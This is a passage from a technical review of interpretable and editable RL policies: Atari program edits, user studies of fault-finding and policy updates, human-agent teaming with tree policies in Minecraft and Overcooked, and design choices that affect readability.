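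The side-effect rate weights all states equally, although one changed action just before a collision can matter more than a hundred on an open road. An edit can also lead the agent into states that the original policy never reached. Researchers therefore need to include states that either policy reaches and compare the two policies' total reward over whole episodes. They could then measure editability as the share of people who reach a high success rate with few side effects within a fixed time.

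### Three edits to Atari programs

INTERPRETER, the method behind *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, is meant to produce programs that people can repair. It first removes inputs that never change, such as the paddles' horizontal positions in Pong. In Seaquest, this leaves 54 of 172 inputs. It then adds the difference between each pair of inputs, so that a single test can compare the player's position with the ball's. Next, it follows the usual distillation loop, fitting ten trees with a limit on the number of leaves, and converts the tree that earns the most reward into nested "if" statements in Python. With 64 nodes, the programs matched or beat the original networks on six of eight Atari games.

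The developers, who include Kohler and Delfosse, then edited some of these programs. In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine. The manual describes the goal as rescuing divers, but the agent's reward came from killing enemies, and neither the network nor the program brought the divers it had collected to the surface. The developers added one rule at the top of a 32-node program:

```
if diver_0.x > 0: return "UP"
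```

The agent then saved at least one diver in 98.5% of cases, compared with 18.6% before.

The success rate is high, but it does not measure side effects. Because the new rule comes first, it overrides the rest of the program whenever its condition holds, so the submarine goes up without shooting or dodging. Any harm would show up in the submarine's score and survival time. The rule also depends on a convention outside the program. Presumably the position is zero when there is no diver to bring up, but a person would have to know this to write or check the rule.

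The Pong edit is easier to analyse. The opponent's paddle follows the ball so closely that their vertical positions have a correlation of 99.9%, and the program used the opponent's position in one of its six tests:

```
if Ball.x <= 0.05:
    if Enemy.y <= 0.25: return "LEFT"
    else: return "RIGHT"
```

In Pong, "LEFT" moves the paddle down and "RIGHT" moves it up. The developers replaced `Enemy.y` with `Ball.y`, which can change the action only when the opponent and the ball are on opposite sides of 0.25. If the two positions use the same scale, such states should be rare in the normal game, but they are common in a variant where the opponent stands still after returning the ball. Consistent with this, the edited program did about as well as before in the normal game, and its performance no longer dropped in the variant. An earlier fix for the same problem had required retraining the network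 with the opponent hidden.

For Tennis, the developers distilled a separate program for each half of the court and added a test to choose between them. The combined program beat a single program of the same total size, 64 nodes, but this approach is closer to a new training method than to a repair.

In these demonstrations, experts fixed problems they already knew about. Earlier work by Delfosse and others had described both the Seaquest and Pong problems, so nobody had to find either one by reading the program. The edits show that a small change to a readable program can fix a known problem without retraining, but not how often other people would find the problem or choose a good edit.

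The paper also includes a study in which 19 machine-learning practitioners rated four kinds of Pong policy from 0 to 10. INTERPRETER's program got the highest ratings for how easily participants thought they could correct it. But no participant actually corrected a policy, and the instructions said "You do not have to carefully read them." The other policies included long polynomials and pages of rules, so the ratings may mostly reflect how the policies looked.

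Even experts can make mistakes when they rewrite a short program. In one example, the paper merges two tests into one, so the paddle should move up only if both conditions hold. But the printed version also returns "UP" when either condition fails, where the original code does nothing. This is probably a misprint, since the full Pong program has the right action. Running both versions on one state where a condition fails would show the difference.

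### Readable names on the wrong quantities

The developers argue that differences between two inputs remain easy to understand because they represent, for example, a distance along one axis. This is true of "player's height minus ball's height". But their Seaquest program also subtracts a submarine's previous horizontal position from a shark's vertical position, which is not a distance along any axis.

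The problem is clearer in a program for fertilizing maize. The developers distilled it from a human expert's rule, which applies 27, 35 and 54 units of fertilizer 39, 45 and 80 days after planting. The program chose the same actions as the expert's rule, and an agricultural expert confirmed that the inputs it used made sense. Yet none of its five tests directly checks the number of days since planting. Two subtract that number from the amount of nitrogen.

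The original rule and the distilled program behave identically, but the original is much easier to edit. To move the second application from day 45 to day 50, an agronomist could change one number in the original rule. In the distilled program, they would first have to find the two tests that determine that date, and changing either one could affect other applications.

### Looking for faults in a game-playing agent

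Three related studies tested how well people find faults in an agent that plays Tug of War, a strategy game built in StarCraft 2. Two players buy buildings that produce soldiers to attack the other side's bases. Before each purchase, the agent builds a search tree, a diagram of possible moves and their predicted results. Participants could read this tree because its states list familiar things such as soldiers and base health. But neural networks made the predictions, so there was no readable policy to edit.

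*Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations* (Lam, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes a case study in which five of the system's own developers and designers spent about four hours examining 13 lost games. They looked mainly at moments just before the agent's estimated chance of winning fell sharply. In one prediction, a damaged base regained health, which is impossible in the game. They then wrote a script to look for the same error elsewhere and found it in four of six lost games. The study shows that experts can find real faults this way, but it had no comparison group and no list of known faults, so it can't show how many they missed.

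Khanna and colleagues ran a controlled test with 65 people who had played strategy games but never taken an AI class. The participants knew that the agent would lose, and looked for problems in two of its decisions. They had 10 to 40 minutes for each. The explanations contained ten known faults, some of which the researchers had exaggerated to make them easier to notice. About half followed a structured review, adapted from US Army debriefings, that required them to say what the agent did, why, and what they would change, and to finish one part of the tree before starting another.

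| | Structured review | No structure |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Recall | 0.233 | 0.080 |
| Precision | 0.179 | 0.116 |

Khanna and colleagues gave credit for both locating and describing a fault, so the recall scores are equivalent to finding about 2.3 of the ten faults with the structured review and 0.8 without it. The review nearly tripled recall even though the explanation stayed the same. A test of readable policies should therefore use the same procedure for all groups. Otherwise, researchers may attribute to the policy an improvement that came from the procedure. Precision is harder to interpret because some reports may have described real problems that were not among the ten.

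Another way to find faults is to write down what should never happen and let a computer search for violations. *Beyond Value* (Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues) tested this approach, called C4RL. Seven graduate students who had taken a course in reinforcement learning spent two hours learning the system and writing rules for Tug of War, such as "a base's health cannot increase". Of their 126 rules, 98 followed from the game's rules, 12 described things that are usually true, and 16 were wrong. Violating a wrong rule would not indicate a fault, and changing the agent to satisfy one could make it worse.

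In a separate case study, developers ran the base-health rule on one lost game. They found violations in 26,540 of the agent's 103,520 predicted changes, although the agent won 80% to 90% of its games against other agents. Many faults may therefore cause no visible failure, so the number of faults a person finds is a poor measure of how much they could improve an agent.

The students did not fix anything, but rules like theirs could also help with the last step of an edit, which is checking the changed program. If an engineer writes a rule that a car must never accelerate towards a nearby obstacle, a computer can check the program against that rule on every recorded state after each change.

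### Telling whether an update helped

People often assume that an update is an improvement. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, tested 280 people on the last step of fixing a policy, judging whether the update is better. An agent moved around a grid, collecting coloured balls and avoiding lava. In each of five rounds, participants corrected the agent's actions, and the system then proposed another ready-made policy that agreed with the corrections. The policies were neural networks, and participants saw only how they behaved.

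One group received no demonstration and had to accept every update. The others watched the old and new policies side by side and chose between them. They saw the policies on the grid where they had given their corrections, on a random grid, or on the grid where the two policies' scores differed most.

The kind of grid people saw mattered most when the update had made the agent worse on average across 18 test grids. People who saw the grid with the largest difference correctly kept the old policy 72.7% of the time. Those who saw the grid they had corrected did so only 42.0% of the time, worse than chance, even though they knew that updates could be harmful. They were about as satisfied with the demonstrations as the other group, and more likely to agree that they could see how their feedback had changed the agent.

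An engineer who tests an edit only in the situation that prompted it could make the same mistake, because the edit may work there and cause harm elsewhere, as in the example of the car on dry roads. Solomon and colleagues needed a known scoring rule to find the most revealing grid. A computer comparing two versions of a program doesn't need one, because it can list the recorded states in which they choose different actions without knowing which action is better. We don't know from this study whether people would judge edits more accurately with such a list, but it would at least direct them to possible side effects.

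### People revising robot programs

An arXiv search for papers since 2025 on people debugging robot programs written by language models found three user studies. In all three, the model wrote the program at a person's request, so none tested edits to a policy that an algorithm had synthesized to earn reward. The search did not cover games, where one experiment let people edit a teammate's tree policy in Overcooked.

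*SHRIMP* (Schroder, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a test of editing. Thirty-five people used a two-armed robot for tasks such as setting a table, and each tried three versions of the system. One hid the robot's plan, another showed its main steps, and the third also let people inspect and edit the details. In every version, people could test the plan in a simulation and reword their request.

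People felt more in control with the editable plan than with the hidden one, and rated the system as more transparent. They revised their plans more often, an average of 6.9 times compared with 3.7. But they were not significantly more successful at the tasks, and they found the editable version more demanding than the one that only showed the plan. A feeling of control is therefore weak evidence that people can make successful edits. The plans were also simpler to edit than most policies because they listed actions in order, whereas changing a test in a policy can affect many situations.

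*RoboCritics* (Kim, White and colleagues, 2026) added automatic checks for problems such as collisions and excessive speed. If a check failed, people could press a button to ask the language model to fix the program. Eighteen people took part, and nine of them had the checks. Programs from those nine scored higher than the others on a ten-point scale in the first task (6.8 against 5.6) and the second (6.7 against 5.4), but the difference in the third was not statistically clear.

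The score came from the same five checks that only one group could see, and it did not measure whether the robot completed its task. One participant described a fix that left the robot stuck trying to avoid an object it could have moved over. Another admitted to pressing the buttons without analysing the problem. The better scores are therefore evidence for automatic checking and repair, rather than for people's ability to read a program and correct it. *SkillComposer* (2026) likewise had its 12 participants, all with little or no experience in robotics or programming, instruct a robot in ordinary language.

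## Tree policies as teammates in shared tasks

When a person and an agent share a task, the person has to act while working out what the agent is doing, and the agent's choices often depend on the person's. Reading the policy could help them divide the work. Here is a made-up tree for a robot that gathers building materials:

```
if the person is chopping wood:
    if the robot has a pickaxe: mine stone
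    else: make a pickaxe
else:
    if the chest holds fewer than 4 pieces of wood: chop wood
    else: make planks
```

A person who needs stone could get the robot to mine some by chopping wood themselves, as long as the robot has a pickaxe. They would be steering the robot through one of its inputs without editing anything. But working this out takes time they could have spent on the task.

### Building a house in Minecraft

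Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, measured the benefits and drawbacks of such explanations in the video game Minecraft. A person and a robot worked on a four-level house made of nearly 90 pieces. The robot collected materials, crafted some items and put its surplus in a shared chest, but only the person could build.

The robot used two kinds of tree, each with four leaves. One inferred what the person was doing, and the other used that inference to choose the robot's action. The researchers wrote the trees by hand and adjusted them after a pilot study with 30 people, so that the robot would be a helpful partner. They compared three displays:

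- **No explanation:** people saw only the game, including the robot's own view of it.
- **Status:** a short phrase gave the tree's current output, such as "Chop Birch Wood".
- **Tree:** people saw the whole tree, with the active path highlighted.

In the first experiment, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play with each display. Every two minutes they answered questions about three levels of "situational awareness", meaning how well someone knows what is going on around them.

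| Level | Example of a question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | What is the robot doing now? | No significant difference |
| Comprehension | Does the robot take the amount of wood in the chest into account? | Tree best, then status, then no explanation |
| Projection | What will the robot do next if the person repeats their current action? | Tree better than no explanation |

The comprehension result is partly due to the test's design. Many of the comprehension questions were about which features and actions the tree contained, so people who had just seen the tree could answer from memory, while the others had to infer the answers from the robot's behaviour. The projection questions are closer to the prediction tests used for other control policies. Some were also about what the person should do to make the robot chop wood, which is the kind of steering a teammate might use.

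In the second experiment, 30 people with at least 20 hours of Minecraft experience built the house themselves. Each built it once alone and then once with each display. They believed they were working with three different robots, but all three used the same policy. People's speeds when building alone fell into two clusters, and the researchers called the faster 17 experts and the other 13 novices.

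Novices finished significantly faster with the status phrase than with the tree or no explanation. The tree gave them no significant advantage over no explanation. Experts were slower with explanations than without them. They were also slower when the display included the robot's inference about what they were doing than when it showed only the robot's choice of action.

Viewers in the first experiment had learned the most about the robot from the tree, but it did not help either group build faster. The viewers had nothing else to do, whereas builders had to look away from their work to read it. Paleja and colleagues suggest that this interruption outweighed the benefit for experts, who may already have expected the robot to behave helpfully. However, builders' answers to a workload questionnaire did not differ significantly between the displays, so it is unclear whether they felt the extra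 burden.

The result for experts is also less certain than the one for comprehension, because the difference was only just significant and the researchers divided people into experts and novices after looking at their building times. A new experiment would need to set the dividing line in advance.

People still rated the robot as more intelligent, and felt closer to it, when they could see its tree than when they had no explanation. The policy was the same each time, so the display must have changed how people felt about the robot without making it a more effective partner.

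### Short messages during play

The Minecraft robot followed trees that people had written. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026) tested explanations from a learned policy in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soups. The agent repeatedly chooses one of twelve subtasks, such as putting an onion in a pot, and a separate policy carries it out. The person sees or hears the chosen subtask as a short message. Like the status phrase in Minecraft, the message gives the agent's current aim but not the conditions that led to it.

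In a pilot study, a message at every time step overwhelmed people. The final version produced messages at least six seconds apart and only at certain moments, such as when the person was in the agent's way. Thirty-eight people, most of them familiar with video games, played four 80-second rounds.

Fernandes and Sardinha report average scores of 125 without messages and 114 with them, but the difference was not significant. Scores rose by about 11 points per round with speech, 8 with text and 5 with no messages, but these differences were not significant either. The researchers acknowledge that they had too few participants to detect effects of this size. Several people in the text group did not notice the messages until later rounds, so their results partly reflect whether they looked at the right part of the screen.

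The agent could also switch subtasks before finishing one, and its actions then no longer matched its last message. A person who planned around that message would be worse off than one who ignored it. The full paper reports that speech weakened people's sense of a bond with the agent, perhaps because they expected more of a partner that talked. But a shorter account of the same experiment reports no significant differences on its questionnaires about collaboration, so this finding needs replication.

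Showing people a forecast of an agent's next actions may be more useful than showing them its current aim. Fernandes and Sardinha describe a 2024 study by Wang and others in which a separate model predicted an Overcooked partner's next actions and displayed them during play. This improved coordination even though the partner's policy was unreadable. During a fast task, knowing what a partner is about to do may matter more than knowing the rule behind it.

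### Editing a partner between rounds

Explaining a policy between rounds gives people time to change it and does not distract them from the game. Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, first showed why someone might want to change a policy. In one Overcooked kitchen, a player tried to pass ingredients across a counter to a published AI partner. The partner froze for about 80% of the rest of the game, and the team scored nothing. The team scored 40 when the player, who had no way to correct the partner, gave up on this plan and worked separately, as the partner did.

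The researchers then ran an experiment with 50 people, ten in each of five conditions:

| Partner | Could people see the policy? | Could the policy change between rounds? |
|---|---|---|
| Editable tree | Yes | Yes, the person could edit it |
| Self-retraining tree | Yes | Yes, through further training |
| Visible fixed tree | Yes | No |
| Hidden fixed tree | No | No |
| Neural network | No | No |

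In each kitchen, all the tree conditions started with the same tree. Its tests used 13 yes-or-no features, such as what each cook was holding and whether a pot was ready. Its leaves contained actions such as "get an onion", and a route planner worked out the individual steps. The researchers trained trees with 256 leaves, then removed redundant and unreachable branches with a method called contextual pruning.

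People with the editable tree could add or remove tests, choose different features, and change the actions in the leaves. Each leaf could contain several actions, each with a probability that people could also change. The interface limited trees to a depth of four, which allows up to 16 leaves, but set no time limit for editing.

After each round, the self-retraining tree trained for five minutes with a simulated partner that imitated the person's recent play. If the new version did worse in simulation, the system kept the old one. The neural network had instead trained with 96 simulated partners of varying skill, a method called Fictitious Co-Play.

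Everyone played four rounds in each of two kitchens and aimed for the highest possible score in the last round. In Forced Coordination, a barrier separated the cooks, so they had to pass items to each other. In Optional Collaboration, they could work separately, but a soup that combined onions and tomatoes earned 50 points instead of 30. The main comparisons used each person's best score from the four rounds:

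| Comparison | Forced Coordination | Optional Collaboration |
|---|---|---|
| Visible and hidden fixed trees | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Editable and visible fixed trees | No significant difference | Editable tree higher |
| Network and editable tree | Network higher | No significant difference |
| Network and the other three trees | Network higher | Network higher |

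Seeing the tree therefore did not measurably help people in either kitchen, even though they could study it between rounds. Being able to edit it helped in one kitchen.

Using each person's best score can favour partners that change, because a person who tries four different policies has more chances of an unusually good round. But people with the editable tree also scored higher than those with the visible fixed tree in the last round alone, so this does not explain the benefit of editing. In Forced Coordination, the last-round results were slightly less clear, because the network's lead over the self-retraining tree was no longer significant.

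In Optional Collaboration, people improved significantly between the first and last rounds, whether they worked with the editable tree or the self-retraining tree. So a policy can get better at working with someone even if that person doesn't edit it. No group improved significantly in Forced Coordination, where average scores with the editable tree fell after the first round and later recovered.

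Paleja and colleagues compare this dip to the early conflicts of a human team still learning to work together. A simpler possibility is that some of the first edits made the policy worse. The experiment measured team scores, not whether each edit had its intended effect, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations. Still, a few people beat the network group's best scores in the third and fourth rounds, which shows that some could turn the tree into an excellent partner.

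The interface suited some people much better than others. Its average usability score was 58, with a standard deviation of 28. The researchers describe scores above 75 as good and below 35 as poor, and some people gave scores in each range.

People who were more familiar with decision trees improved more in Optional Collaboration and did better in the last round. But the last-round analysis covered all 50 participants, including 20 who never saw a tree, so familiarity with trees may partly reflect general technical skill. It does not seem to reflect experience with games, which had no significant relationship with scores.

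People's opinions mostly followed their results. In Optional Collaboration, they rated teamwork with the editable tree as more fluent than with the self-retraining tree or the hidden tree. Their ratings of the editable tree and the network did not differ significantly. In Forced Coordination, ratings did not differ between conditions, although teams with the network scored clearly higher.

### A stronger network and very small trees

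The network was a better player before anyone met it. These are the average scores that each policy earned with a simulated partner from its training:

| Kitchen | Tree | Network | Network's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced Coordination | 315 | 403 | 28% |
| Optional Collaboration | 171 | 295 | 72% |

The hidden tree makes it possible to separate a policy's strength from its readability. People who played with the hidden tree or the network saw no policy, yet the network group scored higher in both kitchens. That difference must come from how well the policies played, so it is not evidence that people work better with partners they cannot read.

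The two policies were also trained differently, the network with many partners and the tree with only one. A fairer comparison would train both the same way, or use a tree and a network that earned similar scores.

More recent work suggests that trees do not have to be weaker. In *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes a tree that predicts what its partner will do and then chooses an action to match. The language model revises the tree after each trial, and the system keeps the new version only if it scores at least as well as the old one. With AI partners, this tree had a higher average score than Fictitious Co-Play in all five Overcooked kitchens, whichever cook it controlled. The paper argues that people can easily inspect and revise such trees, but in its method the language model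 revises them. Giving people this tree in place of the weaker one would be a useful next experiment.

The finding that visibility did not help is also limited by the small size of the trees. After pruning, the tree had two leaves in Forced Coordination and three in Optional Collaboration, so it contained only one or two tests. Someone could probably learn much of the tree's policy by watching the agent for a few rounds.

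The random choices in the leaves also limited what a reader could learn. If a leaf gives a 60% chance of getting an onion and a 40% chance of getting a dish, even a perfect reader would predict the next action correctly only 60% of the time. The researchers tried trees without random choices, which they thought might be easier to understand, but these performed worse after training.

Small groups add to the uncertainty. With two groups of ten, a difference has to be about 1.3 standard deviations for a standard test to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and larger after correcting for several comparisons. The experiment could have missed a moderate benefit from seeing the tree.

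The benefit of editing is better supported, but it may have little to do with reading the learned policy. People could expand a three-leaf tree to 16 leaves, replacing almost everything in it. Someone who knew how to play Overcooked might have done just as well by writing a tree from scratch. Researchers could test this by adding a group that starts with an empty tree. If that group did as well as the editors, the benefit would come mostly from being able to program a partner.

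This might also explain why editing helped more in Optional Collaboration, where the original tree was much weaker and left more room for improvement. Even there, no group came close to 408, the score of two simple hand-written programs that shared ingredients to make mixed soups. Two programs that worked separately scored 306. The comparison shows how much a team could gain by cooperating, though it is not entirely fair to the human teams, because both programs followed the same plan from the start.

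### Rules in plain language

A teammate may not need to read the whole policy if a sentence can convey the useful part. In *Policy Learning with a Language Bottleneck*, Srivastava, Colas and colleagues (2024) had a language model compare an agent's most and least successful attempts at a task and write a rule for doing well. The agent then used the rule in further training.

In one task, the agent had to find its way through a maze in which some cells were coloured. Red cells meant that the best move was south, and blue cells meant north and then east. A rule might be "Upon observing RED, take SOUTH." During training, the agent favoured the action with the highest value of

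Q + λ × log(p)

where Q is the agent's estimate of future reward, p is the probability that the language model assigns to the action when following the rule, and λ controls how much the rule matters.

Suppose λ is 0.25 and the agent is in a red cell. South has a Q of 1.0 and a p of 0.97, while east has a Q of 1.1 and a p of 0.01. With natural logarithms, south comes to about 0.99 and east to −0.05, so the rule makes south the preferred action. If experience had raised the Q for east to 2.5, east would come to 1.35 and be preferred instead. The rule therefore influences the policy but does not fully describe it, so someone who reads only the rule may predict the wrong action.

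Srivastava and colleagues tested whether such rules could help people. They asked 50 students to solve a new maze in as few steps as possible, seeing only the cells they had already visited. One group had no help, another saw a map of a different maze with the best move marked in every cell, and a third received a rule that the agent had learned. The colours had the same meaning in both mazes. People with the rule needed fewer steps than either other group, and they rated their help as more useful than the map group rated theirs.

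The map contained more of the policy, but most of its arrows applied only to the old maze, and people had to discover that the colours were what to remember. If they had been solving the maze on the map, they could have followed the arrows, and the map would almost certainly have been better than the rule. The experiment therefore supports using short rules to carry knowledge to a new situation, but not to understand everything a policy does.

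The rules were also far from complete. A language model using only the final rules, without the agent's learned estimates, never solved the maze within the time limit. The rules still helped people, who could combine them with their own exploration and reasoning. But the same rules might get a low LINT score, because they leave out too much to rebuild the policy.

In another of the paper's studies, 20 people recreated pictures made of coloured shapes by following written descriptions. A language model wrote some descriptions using a learned rule and others without one. People were faster and more accurate with the rule-based descriptions, but only 55% preferred them. About a third preferred the descriptions written without the rule, partly because vaguer instructions left them more freedom. The study shows that a rule can make an AI partner communicate more clearly, but it didn't test whether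 people can read the partner's policy, because participants never saw the rule.

The third study reversed the roles by having twelve people describe photographs of birds for an image generator that tried to recreate them. Half of them received a learned rule such as "Describe the bird's coloration accurately." Their descriptions led to significantly better pictures when the score depended on the bird's colour or species, but not when it depended on the background. One person without a rule wrote that barbed wire was an uncomfortable place for a bird to stop. Much of the benefit probably came from learning what the score rewarded, so stating the goal directly might have helped just as much. The result is also tentative because each group had only six people.

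Srivastava and colleagues warn that a rule can be too vague to use or create false trust where mistakes are dangerous. A rule that is right in most situations may be especially risky, because a teammate has little reason to question it until it fails.

Written information can also change how people approach a task. In *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025) had 60 people carry out a simulated surveillance mission with an AI partner. Some first read documentation about the partner, some practised with it, and others had no preparation. People found it most valuable to know how the partner made decisions and where it was stronger or weaker than they were. Those who read the documentation adopted sophisticated team strategies fastest, but they also became more cautious, which kept them from scoring highly. Bowers and colleagues recommend combining documentation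 with structured training and time to experiment with the partner.

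## Design choices that make synthesized policies easier to read

Before any search begins, the designer decides what the policy can observe and which actions it can choose from, and these decisions already affect how readable the policy will be.

### Inputs and actions

The factory programs in *Scheduling That Speaks* receive five summaries, such as the share of machines that are free, instead of the processing time of every job. They choose among five standard rules of thumb, such as "shortest processing time first", and the chosen rule picks the job. The programs can stay short because code outside them computes the summaries and applies the rules.

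The effect of this restricted vocabulary on performance varied with problem size. With 100 jobs and 20 machines, the programs' schedules took 1.0% longer on average than the best known ones, compared with 7.1% for a neural network that chose among the same five rules and 2.1% for a neural method that generates complete schedules. With 15 jobs and 15 machines, the method that generates complete schedules did better than the programs (6.5% compared with 9.1%).

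Actions that last several steps also shorten a policy. Paleja and colleagues say that actions such as "get an onion" make their Overcooked trees smaller and easier to interpret. This is plausible because a tree that chose every move would have to test where the cook was standing and what was in the way. But all their trees used these longer actions, so their experiment does not measure the benefit. The trees also leave out some detail, such as which route the cook will take.

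A list of named features may leave out something the task requires. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* gives two examples from Atari games. In Seaquest, a policy can't learn to react to low oxygen if its inputs don't include the oxygen bar. In Ms. Pac-Man, object-detection software may treat the maze walls as background, although a player needs them to navigate. Someone reading the resulting policy would find no rule about walls and might not realize that the policy had no information about them.

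Inputs that never change are also worth removing. INTERPRETER, the method in that paper, discards them, which in Seaquest cuts the number of input pairs it has to compare from 14,706 to 1,431. Without this step, the method ran out of memory on the games with the most inputs. The step should also help readers, because the difference between a moving object and a fixed one looks like a comparison of two things but depends only on the moving one.

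The best evidence from people on these choices is that Piltaver and colleagues' respondents preferred meaningful feature names, though a preference is not a test of accuracy.

### How much one test can contain

A test on a single feature is easy to read, but a policy may need many of them to make one simple comparison. Suppose a paddle and a ball can each be at any of eight heights, and the policy has to check whether the paddle is above the ball. One test on the difference between the heights is enough. A tree with single-feature tests needs at least 14, for example seven to find the ball's height and seven more to compare the paddle with it. If the tree is well balanced, though, each decision takes at most four tests.

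INTERPRETER tests the difference between two features, a compromise that spares readers from dealing with weights. On the Atari games, trees restricted to single features earned far lower rewards than the original networks, even with many nodes. The evidence that readers find these differences easy is mostly the developers' own judgement.

*Scheduling That Speaks* allows weighted sums of all five inputs but limits its programs to a depth of 4. The limit comes from Carvalho and colleagues' work, not from a test with readers. A program of that depth can have up to 15 conditions with six numbers each, or 90 numbers.

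The paper also proves a bound on how much reward a depth limit can cost:

|V* − Vᵖ| ≤ (L₁ + L₂) / (1 − γ) × cᵈ

Here V* is the best possible expected reward, Vᵖ is the best that a program of depth d can achieve, and γ is the discount. L₁ and L₂ measure how sharply expected reward changes between similar states. The proof assumes that each condition shrinks the region of states it applies to by at least a factor c < 1.

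If c were one half, four levels would reduce the bound to a sixteenth of its original value. But the proof relies on the region's diameter shrinking, which happens slowly with five inputs. A five-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 has a diagonal of about 2.24, and halving it along four dimensions still leaves a diagonal of 1.41, or 63% of the original. The bound is therefore little help in choosing a depth of 4, and the quality of the schedules is better evidence that this depth is enough.

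### Naming parts of a policy

Some languages let a program name an intermediate result, such as "target speed", and use the name later, but the Karel language in *Synthesizing Programmatic Reinforcement Learning Policies with Large Language Model Guided Search* does not. The paper's prompts forbid variables and extra functions. For a second grid game, they also forbid "and" and "or", so a program that has to check two conditions together must put one "if" inside another. A small grammar like this gives the search fewer options to try but can make programs more deeply nested.

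*Structured Policies for Efficient Knowledge-Guided Learning from Humans* (Zhu, 2026) builds policies from named quantities. A language model turns a person's advice into the policy's structure, and the person's demonstrations determine its numbers. In a landing task, one such policy with 15 adjustable numbers succeeded more often than a neural network with 25 times as many, trained on the same demonstrations. A small policy built from named quantities therefore doesn't always perform worse.

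Zhu then asked 34 people to train a simulated race car. Half gave advice and demonstrations, while the other half gave only demonstrations, which trained a neural network. The first group could read a plain-English summary of the policy, and some reused its terms. One summary used "border" for the marker of a sharp corner, and the participant who read it told the car to accelerate if the road was straight or the corner was gentle, "(border <0.4)". The language model put this condition into the code.

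Names can help people refer to parts of a policy when they want to change it. Zhu did not test whether participants understood their policies, and there are signs that they did not fully understand them. The advice-based policies drove faster than the networks on new tracks, but the people who had trained them did not expect significantly better results there than the people who had trained the networks did. In Lage and colleagues' experiment, each newly defined concept slowed readers by about six seconds, so a name is probably most useful when readers will see it many times.

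### Favouring short programs and round numbers

A length limit treats all programs under the limit as equally good, so useless code can survive, as it did in Seeder and TopOff. A size penalty subtracts something for every part of the program:

score = average reward − λ × size

Suppose one program earns a reward of 100 with 10 tests and another earns 102 with 14. If λ, the penalty per test, is 1, the shorter program wins by 90 to 88. If λ is 0.25, the longer one wins by 98.5 to 97.5. Useless code increases the size without increasing the reward, so a program scores higher without it even if λ is tiny, but the search has to try deleting the code to find that shorter program.

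Readers in a study by Bashir and colleagues gave lower ratings to padded programs, which gives some support for removing useless code. Giving up reward to make a program shorter still is harder to justify, because the evidence comes mostly from small trees and counts of program size.

A penalty on size does nothing about awkward constants. *Scheduling That Speaks* sets its weights by Bayesian optimization, which uses the results so far to predict which weights are worth trying next. This method has no preference for round numbers. One of the conditions it produced is:

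```
1.00 + 0.79 × machine load balance
     - 0.84 × share of machines available
     + 1.20 × share of operations available
     - 0.84 × balance of remaining job times
     - 1.84 × balance of shortest remaining operations > 0
```

Rounding to one decimal place gives 1, 0.8, −0.8, 1.2, −0.8 and −1.8. None of the six numbers goes down, and together they go up by 0.13. If every input is between 0 and 1, as the paper's proof assumes, rounding can raise the sum by at most 0.13 and can never lower it. It can therefore only turn a "no" into a "yes", and only in states where the original sum was between −0.13 and 0. A designer could check recorded states to see how often this happens, or restrict the search to round numbers so that every measured reward already includes the effect of rounding.

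Round numbers probably help readers, but neither Bettman and colleagues nor Virgolin and colleagues tested numbers that weren't round, so we don't know how large the benefit is.

### Programs written by language models

Bosio and Mueller (2024), in *Synthesizing Interpretable Control Policies through Large Language Model Guided Search*, suggest language models as another way to get readable programs. These models learn from code that people wrote, so they should tend towards "concise, human-readable code". At each step, the model receives two of the best programs so far and an instruction to write a better one, which a simulator then scores. A run produces about 10,000 programs and takes around ten hours on one graphics processor.

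Their best program for swinging a pendulum upright is short. In plain notation:

```
x = angle from upright, with its sign reversed
if x is between -0.5 and 0.5:
    torque = 5 × x - 0.9 × angular velocity
else:
    full torque in the direction of motion
```

Far from the top, the program pushes the pendulum the way it is already moving to make it swing higher. Near the top, it uses a standard feedback rule to hold the pendulum up. The constants are round, perhaps because a language model writes numbers as text, much as a programmer would. But the sign in the first line is easy to miss, and rewriting the rule without it would produce a controller that pushes a leaning pendulum further over.

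The program for a second task, catching a ball in a cup, is much less clear. It refers to its eight inputs by number, and Bosio and Mueller added comments afterwards to explain what the numbers mean. Despite the human-written training data, three of its conditions are useless because they check for positions beyond 0.8 metres, which never occur. Two of them check the position of the cup, which cannot move more than 0.25 metres from the centre in either direction. The third checks the position of the ball, and to see that it is useless, a reader also has to know that the ball's string is 0.3 metres long, which keeps the ball within 0.55 metres of the centre.

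Bosio and Mueller removed these conditions by hand and added a rule that lowers the cup slightly when the ball is well above it. In 10,000 simulated attempts with each version, the new rule clearly reduced failures. They had noticed the problem, the ball hitting the side of the cup, by watching the system rather than reading the program. The example shows that the program's creators could edit it, and they suggest user studies of how well it serves other people.

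In *Synthesizing Programmatic Reinforcement Learning Policies with Large Language Model Guided Search*, GPT-4 supplies only the starting programs. The prompts ask for "simple and short" programs without comments. In one task, Karel has to pick up a marker, which opens a door, and then put it on a second marker in the next room. GPT-4's program had one part for each stage, but the program moved too poorly to find everything and earned about half the reward. The search then found a version that solved the task.

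The starting program was easy to follow because its two parts matched the two stages. But the search replaces pieces of the program at random and scores the result only by reward, so nothing protects this structure. The paper mainly compares reward and the number of programs the search has to try. *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (2025) also gives the model visual feedback on how each policy behaves. It describes its policies as transparent and their design process as traceable. A record of how a program developed may help explain why a rule is there, but readers still have to understand the rule itself.

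### Pruning branches that no state can reach

After the search, a designer can still simplify the policy. Paleja and colleagues' contextual pruning removes branches that can never affect an action. It keeps a lower and upper bound for each feature and narrows them as it moves down the tree. All their features are yes-or-no, so the bounds start at 0 and 1.

Here is a made-up tree with three tests:

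```
if pot_ready > 0.5:
    if pot_ready > 0.2: get a dish
    else: wait
else:
    if holding_onion > 1.4: wait
    else: get an onion
```

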